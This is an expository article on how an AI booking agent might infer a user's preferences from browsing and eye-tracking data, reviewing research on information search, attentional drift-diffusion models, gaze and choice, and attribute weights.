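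But a reservation value depends on beliefs and costs as well as tastes. A traveller may skip the durations because they have flown the route before, or because the cells are hard to tap on a phone. *Information Search and Choice in Preference Measurement* (Yang, Toubia and De Jong, 2015) fits one model to both eye movements and choices, and makes the approach conditional on consumers acquiring information strategically. The inference also assumes that preferences guide where people look, but looking at something may also make people like it more.

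### Putting a number on a look

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine such evidence. The agent starts with a *prior*, its probability for each possible preference before it sees the log. It multiplies each prior by how likely that preference made the observed search, and by how likely it made the choice given that search:

P(preference | search, choice) ∝ P(preference) × P(search | preference) × P(choice | search, preference)

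Rescaling the results so that they add up to one gives the *posterior*, the agent's updated probabilities.

Suppose the agent's prior probability that the traveller cares about layovers is 0.5. Travellers who care open the layover cell 90% of the time, and those who don't care open it 30% of the time, perhaps out of curiosity. Both kinds are equally likely to make this booking, so the booking alone leaves the probability at 0.5.

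| What the agent observes | Probability if they care | Probability if they don't | Posterior that they care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller opens the layover cell | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Traveller leaves it shut | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.125 |
| Traveller opens it on a page where everyone does | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first row, 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. In the second row, the same steps give 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. With these numbers, a closed cell is stronger evidence than an open one, because people who don't care are seven times as likely as those who do to leave the cell closed, while people who care are only three times as likely as those who don't to open it.

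The third row describes a page that shows the layover cell first, so every visitor opens it. The log entry is the same as in the first row, but it should leave the agent's estimate of the person's preferences unchanged. An agent therefore needs to know how the page was laid out as well as what the person did on it.

Robotics researchers have reached a similar view. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) interpret the many kinds of human behaviour that robots can learn from as choices, often implicit, that people make to serve their goals. These behaviours include demonstrating a task, comparing two outcomes, pushing a robot's arm away and switching the robot off. Someone who pushes the arm away chooses to do that over letting it carry on, which is evidence that they disliked where the arm was heading. The researchers propose interpreting sources of evidence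 that nobody has used yet in the same way.

Opening a cell fits the recipe because the person could have left it shut. To apply the recipe, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and how well each action would have served each possible goal. The example assumes the values 0.9 and 0.3 instead of deriving them this way, and the posterior is only as accurate as those values.

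### When the assumed search is wrong

Gabaix and colleagues had 129 Harvard students play ten games like the one with three projects. In that game, 33% of the students opened project 2 first, as Weitzman's model recommends, and 65% opened project 3. Across the five games in which the model recommends opening the long shot first, students did so 34% of the time. A short-sighted rule, which treats each opening as if it were the last, predicted 63% of the first moves. In the three-project game, the gain under this rule is 0.76 × (10 − 1) − 1 = $5.84 for opening project 3 and $0.80 for opening project 2.

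An agent that assumes these students search perfectly could explain why most of them opened project 3 first only by concluding that they value a $21 prize at less than $19.80. Ordinary risk aversion would not explain this, because Gabaix and colleagues found that standard amounts of it do not change the recommended move. The agent would therefore infer that the students unusually dislike long shots, when they had only failed to plan two steps ahead. They had little reason to plan, because the better order earns only $0.08 more on average ($7.11 versus $7.03).

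Checking the agent against final choices might not expose the error. The two models predicted how the games ended about equally well, partly because luck decided so much. They differed clearly only in the order of opening.

In a second experiment, 388 students used Mouselab to choose among eight goods with ten attributes each. Every cell held an amount of money, and a good was worth the sum of its row. Nobody can compute the ideal search for a table this large, so Gabaix and colleagues tested only the short-sighted rule and some simpler ones. With a time limit on each choice, the short-sighted rule predicted the student's choice 54% of the time, against 13% for guessing. It did worse at predicting which goods students would neglect. They opened two or three boxes even for the goods that looked worst at the start, while the rule predicts one at most, so an agent that trusted the rule would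 have mistaken the extra looks for interest in those goods.

When the students could set their own pace, they opened 26 boxes per choice, though the rule predicted fewer than 16 given what their time was worth. Gabaix and colleagues could match the observed number by lowering the assumed cost of opening a box from 0.49 cents to 0.18 cents. An agent could instead assume that the students cared more about the goods, and it could not tell from the number of openings alone which explanation was right.

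Position also affects what people look at, since people using Mouselab tend to start at the upper left and move right. In this experiment, the leftmost columns were also the most informative, so habit may explain many of the 91% of openings that followed the efficient order within a row.

Attention can also follow what people have just read. In *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, Conlon (2025) ran an experiment in which he set the value of each attribute, so he knew what participants ought to want. They reacted much more to some attributes than to others. Telling them an attribute's value greatly increased their attention to it, even when they already knew that value. A banner about layovers could get more people to open the layover cells without changing how many care about layovers.

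These errors grow with more data. Suppose the booking page always shows the layover cell first, but the agent keeps using 0.9 and 0.3. Each booking triples its odds that the traveller cares about layovers. After three bookings it puts the probability at 96%, and it would do the same for every other customer. A more careful agent would allow for several models of the page. If it gave a 50% chance that everyone opens the cell, one opening would raise its probability that the traveller cares from 0.5 to only 0.59.

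### A travel experiment with menus, looks and rankings

Cattaneo and colleagues applied their theory to data from an experiment by Wang and Zhu, which recorded menus, what information people looked up, their choices and their stated preferences. Thirty-nine people each made 48 choices among up to four ways of travelling, with a default that was always available and worse than the rest. They could open the price and travel time of each option before choosing, and they ranked the options at the end.

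The researchers estimated preferences from menus and choices alone, allowing preferences to differ between people. They assumed that people go down the list in order, and that anyone who takes the default has not effectively considered the alternatives. Among the 37 people whose rankings put the default last, the estimates differed from the rankings by an average of about four percentage points across all six pairs of options. For example, they estimated that 76% preferred the second option to the first, and 78% ranked them that way.

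This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to do without process data, but the test was easy. People took the default in only about 3% of the choices between two options, so the model's correction for overlooked options was roughly 5%, and simply counting those choices would have given similar answers. The estimates are also imprecise, and the 76% could be anything from 52% to 100% after allowing for each person having made many choices. An agent also needs to know what one user wants, and these estimates only describe how preferences vary across a group.

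The recorded looks were hard to interpret. When all four options were available, people opened no cells in 54% of tasks. The experimenters had told them the general pattern of prices and times, so they could choose without checking. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore do not treat an unopened cell as evidence of inattention, and an agent that treated it as evidence of indifference would have been wrong about many of these people.

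The data on looks alone also did not show options competing for attention. Across 76 comparisons between a smaller menu and a larger one that contained it, people opened information about a given option less often in the larger menu in 33 cases and more often in 43. None of the differences was significant. Cattaneo and colleagues put more weight on a combined measure, the share of tasks in which a person either opened information about an option or chose it. This share was lower in the larger menu in 70 of the 76 comparisons. But people tend to choose any given option less often from a larger menu even if they consider every option, so the combined measure would probably have fallen anyway.

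### Whether economics needs anything besides choices

Some economists reject this line of work. In 2005, Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec argued that brain data would transform the understanding of choice. Gul and Pesendorfer replied in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). As Caplin and Dean summarise their position, economics is only about the act of choosing, so other kinds of data are essentially irrelevant.

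Caplin and Dean share some of the worry behind this. They think that concepts such as mental accounts and rules of thumb are loose enough to fit any observation, and that a large amount of psychological data could make the problem worse. They propose holding new data to the same standard as choices, by stating exactly which observations would contradict a theory. They see no valid distinction between choice data and other data. Their own experiment supports this view, since final choices alone could not have tested either of their models of search.

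Masatlioglu and colleagues reply, more fundamentally, that the traditional way of inferring preferences from choices already relies on a claim about the mind, which is that people consider everything on offer. In an example adapted from theirs, a supermarket sells two large boxes, X and Y, which don't fit in the same aisle, and a small one, Z. It keeps Y and Z in the first aisle and moves X there only when Y sells out. One customer never goes past the first aisle. When everything is in stock, they choose Z over Y, and when Y has sold out, they choose X over Z, so they like X best and Y least. Yet they never buy X while Y is in stock, and if Z sells out they buy Y. Bernheim and Rangel proposed judging what is good for people directly from such choices, with no model of how people choose, and their rule would rank Y above X.

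An economist could forecast this shop's sales well without knowing the reason for the customer's purchases, as long as the shelves stay the same. An agent shopping for the customer needs to know the reason, because it can reach the second aisle. If it learned from the purchases alone, it would bring home Z when everything was in stock and Y when Z had sold out, leaving X on the shelf both times.

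## Do people look longer at what they prefer, or come to prefer what they look at?

In the example log from the booking page, the traveller looked at flight A longest and last, and booked it. In laboratory experiments, people also tend to choose the option they looked at longer, and the one they looked at last. What an agent should conclude from the extra time on A depends on why the traveller spent it there.

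Perhaps they liked A and kept going back to it. The long look is then further evidence, beyond the booking, that they prefer A. Or perhaps they looked at A more because it was at the top of the table, and looking at it longer led them to choose it. In that case the booking is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because a different layout might have led them to book C. Or perhaps they had already decided on A and were just looking at it while they moved to press the button. An agent that already knows about the booking then learns nothing more from the look.

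For most of the past fifteen years, the leading model has been that looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it. Two studies from 2026 found that some of this model's main predictions fail.

### How looking could tip a choice

The model builds on the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person choosing between two options accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. The threshold they reach determines the choice, and the time they need to reach it determines most of the response time. The *drift* is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards a threshold. In the basic model it depends only on the difference in value between the options. In the *attentional drift-diffusion model* it also depends on where the person is looking, because the other option counts for less:

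drift while looking left = *d*(*vL* − *θvR*)

drift while looking right = *d*(*θvL* − *vR*)

Here *vL* and *vR* are the values of the left and right options, and *d* sets the overall speed. Positive drift leads to the left option and negative drift to the right one. The weight *θ* (theta) lies between 0 and 1. At 1, looking makes no difference, and at 0, only the option the person is looking at counts. With *θ* at 0.5, two equally good options and two equally bad ones give opposite results:

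| Value of each option | Drift while looking left | Drift while looking right | Evidence moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *d*(1 − 0.5) = 0.5*d* | *d*(0.5 − 1) = −0.5*d* | the option the person is looking at |
| −1 | *d*(−1 + 0.5) = −0.5*d* | *d*(−0.5 + 1) = 0.5*d* | the other option |

The bias reverses because halving the weight of something bad makes it seem less bad. Subtracting the second drift from the first gives the effect of looking, which is *d*(1 − *θ*)(*vL* + *vR*). This effect should therefore grow with the combined value of the options and change direction when that value is negative. One of the 2026 studies tested the growth and the other tested the reversal.

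An agent that trusted the model could correct for the effect of looking on choice. Suppose *θ* is 0.5 and a traveller comparing two acceptable flights, A and C, looks at A for 70% of the time. On average, A counts for 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85 of its value, and C for 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65. The evidence drifts towards A whenever A is worth more than 0.65 / 0.85, or 76%, as much as C. Booking A would then suggest only that the traveller values A at least about three-quarters as much as C, whereas booking C would suggest that they value C at least 1.3 times as much as A. If the model is right, people reveal most about their preferences when they choose the option they looked at less.

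### Hungry students and snacks

In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) introduced the model and tested it on 39 Caltech students who had been asked not to eat for three hours. The students rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then made 100 choices between two snacks while an eye tracker followed their gaze. Afterwards they ate one of the snacks they had chosen. Because the students rated the snacks before choosing, the researchers could compare choices with the same difference in ratings but different patterns of looking.

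The students picked the higher-rated snack 78% of the time. For a given difference in ratings, they were more likely to pick the snack they had looked at longer, and the one they had looked at last. The best group estimate of *θ* was 0.3, meaning that a snack lost 70% of its value while the student looked at the other one.

How much the students liked a snack did not seem to affect where they looked. They looked first at the snack they liked better only about half the time, and the looks between the first and the last were not longer for well-liked snacks than for others. Habit mattered more. 74% of first looks went to the left, and students who looked left first more often also chose the left snack more often.

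Krajbich and colleagues also simulated the reverse explanation, in which people look longer at whichever snack they are leaning towards. This could reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but only by generating more separate looks per choice than the students made. They took this as evidence for their own model, but stressed that their data could not establish that looking affects choice, because the students had looked wherever they liked.

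### Some people's choices follow their gaze more closely

When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, the average *θ* was 0.52, but it varied widely between students. These differences appear to be stable. In *Attention and Choice Across Domains*, Smith and Krajbich (2018) had 44 students choose between snacks, and most of them also chose between gambles for snacks, gambles for money, and ways of splitting money with another participant. In every task, looking at an option for an extra half second went with an increase of about 25% in the likelihood of choosing it. Students whose choices followed their gaze closely in one task tended to do the same in others, with correlations between 0.56 and 0.71 for the three tasks that did not involve sharing. The link between gaze and choice was also stronger in students with more "tunnel vision", measured in a separate test by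 how much worse they were at spotting targets further from a cue.

Such differences affect how far an agent can trust a user's choices. *Unraveling information processes of decision-making with eye-tracking data* (Ting and Gluth, 2024) describes a 2019 reanalysis by Thomas and colleagues, which found that the strength of a person's gaze bias predicts how often they pick the better option. If one user nearly always picks the flight they like best and another often picks the flight they happened to look at most, a booking is better evidence of the first user's preferences than of the second's.

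An agent might try to estimate *θ* for its own user. Smith, Krajbich and Webb (2019), in *Estimating the dynamic role of attention via random utility*, show that a standard logistic regression can estimate it from only the choices, the options' values and each option's share of the looking time. This takes a fraction of a second, while the older method took hours. But when they applied it to the 39 students from the first study, 12 had estimates below zero, which the model does not allow, and the estimates correlated only 0.57 with those from the older method. The regression also requires the value the person places on each option. The snack experiments had ratings for this, but an agent is usually trying to work out those values.

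### Controlling where people look

To find out whether looking causes choosing, experimenters have to control how people look at the options. Some show one option for longer than the other, some wait until a person is looking at a particular option and then ask for a decision, and others direct only the first look. The second technique could also be used to steer people. *A Meta-Analysis on the Effect of Visual Attention on Choice* (Bhatnagar and Orquin, 2022) combined the results of such experiments for choices between two options based on personal taste. If looking had no effect, people would choose the option favoured by the manipulation half the time.

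| What the experimenters controlled | Choices of the favoured option | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 54.1% | 52.3–56.0% |
| Location of the last look | 53.2% | 51.8–54.7% |
| Location of the first look | 50.7% | 49.7–51.6% |

Viewing time and the last look do affect choices, but not by much, and correcting for publication bias shrinks the effects slightly further.

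Effects of this size should hardly change how an agent interprets a choice. Suppose that on a neutral page, travellers who prefer A book it 75% of the time, and travellers who prefer C book A 25% of the time. If an agent initially considers both preferences equally likely, it should be 75% sure that a traveller who books A prefers it. Now suppose the page shows A for longer, and this raises the odds of booking A by the average amount in the meta-analysis for both kinds of traveller. The booking rates rise to about 78% and 28%, so the agent should be 73% sure instead of 75%.

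The snack experiments implied a much stronger effect, with the option a person wasn't looking at losing 70% of its value. The gap may exist because, when people look freely, much of the link between gaze and choice comes from something other than gaze influencing choice.

### Eyes that arrive after the decision

Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026) propose such a reason in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*. They reanalysed six food-choice studies, including the original one, to test two predictions of the attentional model that Krajbich helped develop.

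The first prediction is that the last look should be a better guide to the choice when a person likes both snacks a lot, because in the formula the push grows with the combined value of the options. Four of the datasets recorded the last look. Its link with choice did not grow stronger as combined value rose in any of them, and in some it grew weaker.

The model's second prediction is that someone who picks the snack they rated lower probably looked at it for an unusually long time, because the extra looking had to make up for its lower value. Simulations of the model show this clearly. In the real data, people looked longer at the snack they chose, but by about the same margin whether or not the choice agreed with their ratings.

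This second test relies on accurate ratings. Someone who rates a chocolate bar highly may want something salty by the time they choose, so a choice that seems inconsistent may match what they want at that moment. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that noisy ratings would blur the distinction. But when they added random variation between trials to the model, it still predicted longer looks for inconsistent choices.

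In the alternative they propose, looking has no effect on the decision. After a person decides, their eyes move to the chosen option, usually reaching it before they press the key. Suppose someone decides after 1.5 seconds, looks at the chosen snack 0.3 seconds later, and presses the key another 0.3 seconds after that. Their last look is then at the snack they chose, regardless of where they were looking before.

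The same delay explains the *gaze cascade*, in which the probability that people are looking at their eventual choice rises steadily in the moments before they respond. In each choice the eyes jump to the chosen option once, but the jump happens at different times in different choices, so the average rises smoothly. If people sometimes press the key before their eyes reach the chosen option, the rise should continue after the key press. Most participants did look at the chosen snack for a larger share of the 200 milliseconds after the key press than of the 200 milliseconds before it. The task design may have contributed, because the rejected snack usually disappeared after the response, so people may have learned to look at the one that would stay.

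This account would also explain why people who are asked to pick the item they want less look more at that item. A traveller deleting flights from a shortlist may therefore look longer at each flight they are about to delete, and an agent that treated long looks as a sign of liking would get their preferences backwards.

The new model does not explain everything. Looking time predicted choices more strongly in the data than in the model. In choices with only two or three looks, a longer first look also made people more likely to choose the snack they had seen first, which the model cannot explain because in the model the decision comes later. Zylberberg and colleagues also set the delay before the eye movement to make the model match the size of the observed effects, and the delay they needed is long compared with that of monkeys trained to report simple decisions with their eyes, which take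 only about a tenth of a second.

Some of the link between gaze and choice therefore probably forms before the decision. *Overt visual attention modulates decision-related signals in the frontal cortex* supports this with brain recordings in which looking at an option amplified signals of the evidence building up for it. Yet a model that included both an effect of looking before the decision and an eye movement after it still wrongly predicted longer looks for inconsistent choices. No model that Zylberberg and colleagues tried fits all of the data.

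### When every option is bad

The attentional model predicts that the bias will reverse for losses, which is easier to check than a change in its strength. *Attention and range-normalized sequential integration in aversive value-based choices* (Eum, Gonzalez and Rangel, 2026) tested this in two experiments, with 72 and 50 participants. People chose between two gambles that could only win money or two that could only lose it. The first experiment showed the probabilities as coloured dots and the second showed the gambles as numbers. Participants received $40 for taking part, and their losses came out of it.

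People favoured the gamble they had looked at longer and the one they had looked at last, about equally for gains and losses. The researchers developed their analysis on half of the participants in each experiment before checking the data from the other half, where they found the same result. Because the bias did not reverse for losses, the findings rule out the original formula, at least if people treat losses as negative values.

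Eum and colleagues suggest that people instead judge each option by its place in the range of what is available:

normalised value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In the first experiment, the losing gambles cost between $4.50 and $5.50 on average. A gamble worth −$5.50 scores 0, one worth −$4.80 scores 0.7 and one worth −$4.50 scores 1. No score is negative, so looking at a gamble favours it for losses as it does for gains.

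Another explanation is that looking at an option gives it a fixed bonus, whatever the option is worth. Response times can help distinguish the two explanations. If looking only adds a fixed bonus, people should take as long to choose between two mild losses as between two severe ones that are equally far apart in value. If the option they aren't looking at loses part of its normalised value, they should choose faster between mild losses, and they did in both experiments. But the matching pattern for gains was not significant in the second experiment, and a model with only the fixed bonus best fitted many people in the first. Eum and colleagues conclude that looking has both effects.

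That conclusion makes it harder to correct for the effect of looking on choice, because *θ* depends heavily on what else is in the model. In the first experiment, the average *θ* was about 0.75 in the model with a fixed bonus but about 0.2 in the model without one. An agent could therefore treat a person's gaze as having almost no influence or a lot, depending on which model its designer picked.

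If gaze follows the decision, that would also explain why losses made no difference, since people would look at the option they had chosen whether it was good or bad. Eum and colleagues reply that people favoured the gamble they had looked at longer in total, which a final glance explains less well. But a final glance adds to the total, and the model of Zylberberg and colleagues also produces a link between total looking time and choice, though a weaker one than in the snack data. Normalising the values does not solve the problem with the snacks either, because the effect of looking on choice would still grow with the combined normalised value.

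In earlier experiments, however, when experimenters showed unpleasant foods one at a time, people became less likely to choose those they had seen for longer. Eum and colleagues think the effect may depend on whether people can avoid a bad outcome. If so, a long look at an unpleasant flight should count against it if the traveller can stay at home, but in its favour if they have to fly and every flight is unpleasant. They propose testing both situations in the same people.

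### Looking in order to find out

None of these models explains well why people look where they do before deciding. Other researchers treat looking as a way to gather information at a cost, like opening a box in Weitzman's model. Ting and Gluth explain that, in these information-gathering models, a person starts with a vague estimate of each option's value, and each look makes one estimate more precise.

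Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021), in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, calculated that the best options to look at are those whose estimated value is both high and uncertain. A traveller gains little from studying a flight that is clearly bad, or a good one they have taken many times. In this account, where people look depends on uncertainty as well as preference, so they may hardly glance at a familiar favourite.

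In this account, looking can still affect the choice if people start out expecting too little. Suppose two snacks are both worth 6 to someone who initially expects 0 and gives that expectation the same weight as one look. After three looks at the left snack, their estimate is (0 + 6 + 6 + 6) / 4 = 4.5. After one look at the right snack, it is (0 + 6) / 2 = 3. They choose the left one, although they would enjoy both equally. If they had expected 6 from the start, the extra looks would have made no difference.

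The model by Callaway and colleagues relies on such low expectations. So does a related model that Jang and colleagues published in 2021, in which attention improves the quality of the evidence rather than increasing the amount. Zylberberg and colleagues tested both models on the snack data and found much the same failures as in the attentional model. The model by Jang and colleagues even predicted that people would tend to pick the snack they had looked at less in choices lasting about 1.5 seconds.

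How much preference affects where people look seems to depend on the task. Smith and Krajbich found little relationship between value and gaze in most of their tasks, as in the original snack study. But in the task where 36 students split money with another participant, 14 took the selfish option nearly every time. These students were more likely to look first at the larger sum for themselves when it was much larger, so their gaze reflected what they already wanted. Eum and colleagues' participants also spent more time looking at the better gamble.

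Outside such experiments, page layout may matter at least as much. *The Visual Environment and Attention in Decision Making* (2021) combined 122 eye-movement results and found that visual factors, such as an option's position, size and salience, affect where people look at least as much as their preferences and other cognitive factors do.

### What a long look is worth to an agent

The four explanations lead to different conclusions from the same look:

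| Explanation | If the agent has not seen the choice | If the agent has seen the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Looking pushes the choice | A long look makes the person more likely to choose the option, even if they do not prefer it | The choice is weaker evidence of preference if the person looked longer at the chosen option, and stronger if they looked at it less |
| Preference draws the eye | A long look suggests that the person prefers the option | A long look at the chosen option strengthens the evidence, and one at a rejected option suggests a close second |
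| The eye follows the decision | The last look is a good guide to the choice | The last look adds nothing |
| Looking gathers information | A long look suggests that the option seemed promising and the person was unsure about it | A long look suggests uncertainty, and a short look at a familiar option does not suggest dislike |

An agent can guess a choice it hasn't seen without knowing whether looking leads to preference or preference leads to looking. In Smith and Krajbich's tasks, people chose the option they had looked at last 68–76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The last look is therefore a reasonable basis for a guess, unless the person was choosing by eliminating options.

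Once the traveller has booked A, the explanations differ on whether a long look at A makes it more or less certain that the traveller prefers it. Since looking had only small effects in controlled experiments, an agent would do best to estimate how much the traveller likes A from the booking and adjust that estimate little, if at all, for the long look. It could also ignore looks from roughly the last half-second before the click, which are the most likely to come after the traveller has decided. That would be harder with a webcam, which measures timing less accurately than a laboratory eye tracker.

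The earlier looks at C are more useful, because they show that the traveller considered C and still booked A. Even if looking influences choices, it can't have influenced this one much, because the traveller divided their time almost evenly between the two flights, with 1.8 seconds on A and 1.4 on C. With *θ* at 0.5, the attentional model would predict A as the likelier choice as long as A was worth more than 92% as much as C.

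## Do looks at price, quality or risk show how much each one matters?

An agent booking the traveller's next trip will face new prices and layovers, so it needs to know more than that they liked flight A. It needs *attribute weights*, numbers for how much each attribute matters to the traveller. In the example log, the traveller spent 1.8 seconds on prices, 1.9 on layovers and none on durations. These times are only a rough guide to the weights. People tend to look more at attributes that matter more to them, but many other things also affect where they look.

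### From weights to choices

The standard choice model gives each option a *utility*, which is a weighted sum of its attributes:

utility = (price weight × price) + (layover weight × layover)

Suppose the traveller's weights are −2 for every $100 and −0.5 for every hour of layover. Flight A then scores −6.7, B −9.6 and C −8.3. People don't always choose the option with the highest score, so the *logit* formula turns the scores into probabilities:

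P(A) = e^(utility of A) / [e^(utility of A) + e^(utility of B) + e^(utility of C)]

This gives 80% for A, 4% for B and 16% for C. The ratio of the weights means that this traveller dislikes an hour of layover as much as paying $25 more. An agent could use that exchange rate to judge flights the traveller has never seen.

We can learn little about the exchange rate from a single booking. The traveller paid $20 more for A than C would have cost and saved four hours of layover, which suggests that an hour is worth at least $5 to them. They never saw B's layover, so the booking sets no upper limit. Marketing researchers narrow the range with *choice-based conjoint analysis*, in which people repeatedly choose among several options with different mixes of attributes.

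There are two ways to add looks to this model. The first multiplies each weight by a number that depends on how much the person looked at the attribute. If the traveller had barely glanced at layovers, a multiplier of 0.5 would cut the value of an hour from $25 to $12.50. The second treats a lack of looks as evidence that the person ignored the attribute (*attribute non-attendance*), and gives ignored attributes a weight of zero.

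### Looking without using, and using without looking

Setting an attribute's weight to zero because someone ignored it requires a rule for what counts as ignoring. Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley, in *Visual attention and attribute attendance in multi-attribute choice experiments* (2015), counted an attribute as ignored in a choice if it got fewer than two fixations, and as ignored throughout if this happened in more than half of the choices. By this measure, only a minority of people systematically ignored any attribute. People's reports of what they had ignored differed substantially from the eye-tracking data, but each source added information about their preferences that the other lacked. Balcombe and colleagues shrank the weights of skipped attributes rather than setting them to zero.

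Caution seems wise when inferring from eye movements that someone ignored an attribute. *Using eye tracking to account for attribute non-attendance in choice experiments* (2018) tested several rules for making this inference, using choices between coffees with sustainability labels. Some of the labels that people skipped had no influence on their choices, but under every rule, price still mattered to people classified as ignoring it. People may need only one glance to read a price, and a rule that requires two fixations would miss that glance.

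People can also look at an attribute without using it to choose. *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper, 2018) analysed 59 people's choices between coffee makers and 70 people's choices between laptops. Each product had six attributes, and everyone looked at all six at some point. Yet the researchers concluded from their models that most people used only three or four, and almost nobody used all six.

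Yegoryan and colleagues avoided a fixed cutoff by letting looks change the probability that a person uses an attribute. Suppose these probabilities are 0.9 for price, 0.6 for layover and 0.2 for duration. The probability that the person uses price and layover but ignores duration is then 0.9 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.43. The model calculates this probability for every combination of attributes, then updates it according to how well that combination explains the person's choices. Each attribute has its own baseline, so it can take more looks at a picture of a coffee maker than at its price to reach the same probability of use.

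Adding gaze improved the fit in both datasets. To test prediction, Yegoryan and colleagues repeatedly left out one choice per person and predicted it from the others. Every model that allowed tastes to differ between people predicted more than 64% of these choices correctly, against 25% for guessing. The models differed less in prediction than in fit. Choices alone were enough to recover the general pattern of which attributes people ignored. Gaze mainly helped match patterns to individual people, which is more useful to an agent with one user than to a company studying a market.

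A larger experiment shows that a model can overstate the effect of looking. In *An integrated modelling approach examining the influence of goals, habit and learning*, Blake, Dubey and colleagues (2020) had Australian adults make 20 choices from seven drinks and a "no drink" option. They fitted their models to 139 people and predicted how often another 13 would choose each option. One model treated looking time as a separate influence on choice, while the other allowed for unmeasured causes that affect both looking and choosing. The first model's predicted shares were off by an average of 9.8 percentage points, and the second's by 1.3.

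The first model was a weak baseline, though. It predicted that people would choose bottled water 59% of the time, but they chose it 20% of the time. Predicting equal shares for all eight options would have missed by only 3.9 points. Both models also used gaze, so comparing them does not show what gaze data adds to choice data. More usefully, 35–47% of the apparent effect of looking on choice disappeared once the model allowed for causes that looking and choice share. An agent that multiplied weights by looking time without such a correction could count the same preference twice.

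### When skipping a cell is evidence

Yang and colleagues, whose laptop data Yegoryan and colleagues reused, instead modelled each look as a decision to read another cell or to stop and choose. As in Weitzman's model, people look only where it seems worth the effort, so someone who doesn't care about antivirus software has little reason to check how long the subscription lasts. The model can therefore use both looks and choices to estimate the weights.

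The model uses the short-sighted rule of Gabaix and colleagues, in which people treat each look as if it were the last. It also allows for influences unrelated to taste. People's eyes tend to move to nearby cells, people look less as they tire, and they may need to read a cell more than once to remember it. In the experiment, participants went back to 62% of the cells they had looked at.

The 70 participants each answered 20 questions, with four laptops per question, and had a small chance of winning a laptop they had chosen. Yang and colleagues fitted the models to 8 to 16 of the questions and predicted choices in the last four. They scored each model by the average probability it gave to the laptop the person chose. The percentages below come from converting the log-odds in their regression, so they are approximate and describe a typical participant.

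| Questions used for fitting | Choices and a model of search | Choices only | Choices, counting only the cells seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68% | 45% | 43% |
| 12 | 71% | 68% | 62% |
| 16 | 75% | 71% | 68% |

Gaze data helped most when there were few choices to learn from. Eight questions with gaze data worked about as well as twelve without it. Asking four more questions would be much easier than tracking the user's eyes. But a record of how the user searched could help an agent that has seen only a few bookings and avoids asking the user questions.

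The model in the last column uses the log in the simplest way: it sums only the cells each person had seen. It did worse than a model that assumed people had seen everything. If someone skips the price, leaving it out of the sum means that question provides no information about how much price matters to them. The full model treats the skip as a sign that price matters little to them.

Modelling search also made the weights differ more across attributes. Compared with estimates from choices alone, processor speed's share of total importance rose from 28% to 34%, while hard-drive capacity's fell from 20% to 14%. People generally looked most at the attributes with the largest weights, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This correlation is partly circular, because the model used looks to estimate the weights. But it is still 0.83 when the weights come from choices alone, so most of the agreement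 does not depend on modelling search.

An attribute's share of looks is still a poor substitute for its weight. Screen size got 21% of the looks and price got 18%, but weights estimated from choices alone gave screen size 14% of the importance and price 20%. An agent that used shares of looks as weights would have paid too much for screen size.

### Lasting weights and passing attention

Looking at an attribute may also briefly increase its influence on a choice. Fisher (2021), in *A multiattribute attentional drift diffusion model*, extended the attentional drift-diffusion model to separate this temporary boost from lasting values. He had 34 students rate foods, then make 300 choices between pairs of foods. Each pair combined one food they liked with one they disliked, and they had to eat at least three bites of both foods in a pair they had chosen.

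In the fitted model, an attribute kept about 80% of its value while the student was looking at the other attribute, and an option kept about 60% while they were looking at the other option. Yang and Krajbich, in *Attentional dynamics in multi-attribute preferential choices* (2020), found a similar pattern in five datasets and found that the two discounts generally multiply. With Fisher's numbers, while a person looks at one attribute of one option, the other attribute of the other option would count for 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of its value.

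Choices alone can't show whether an attribute has a lasting weight or got a temporary boost from being looked at. Fisher estimates that this boost is small. Suppose price and layover matter equally to a traveller who spends 75% of their time looking at prices, and that each attribute counts for 80% of its value while the traveller looks at the other. Ignoring the discount between options, price counts on average for 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 95% of its value, and layover for 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 85%. Looking at prices three times as long gives them only 12% more influence, so an agent that set the price weight at three times the layover weight would be badly wrong.

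Like the earlier snack studies, Fisher's study relied on ratings that an agent would not have. It extends a model that accurately describes many of the links between gaze, choices and response times in simple choices, although Zylberberg, Eum and their colleagues found that some of that model's predictions fail. Yang and Krajbich found that people look more at attributes with higher weights, but one commenter on their talk pointed out that the model that estimated those weights used gaze as an input. Their model is therefore circular in the same way as the laptop study.

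### Gains, losses and probabilities

Prospect theory, the leading model of how people choose between gambles, has its own versions of attribute weights. *Loss aversion* is how much more losses count than gains. Suppose a coin toss wins $100 or loses $60. If losses count double, the toss is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 2 × 60 = −10, and a person refuses it. If losses count 1.5 times as much, it is worth 5, and the person accepts it. Two other numbers describe how sensitive a person is to differences in amount and in probability.

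Pachur, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect Theory Reflects Selective Allocation of Attention*, estimated each person's loss aversion and sensitivity to probabilities from their choices, then compared these estimates with how long the person had kept each kind of box open in MouselabWEB. People who spent more time on losses relative to gains were more loss-averse, and people who spent less time on probabilities were less sensitive to them. In a second experiment, directing attention towards losses or gains changed loss aversion, so the link is at least partly causal.

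The links are weak, however. Pachur (2019), in *Predicting preference from attention*, reports correlations of 0.22, 0.35 and 0.24 for the three numbers, so attention accounts for 5% to 12% of the differences between people. An agent could use attention to adjust a first guess about a new user's loss aversion, but not to measure it.

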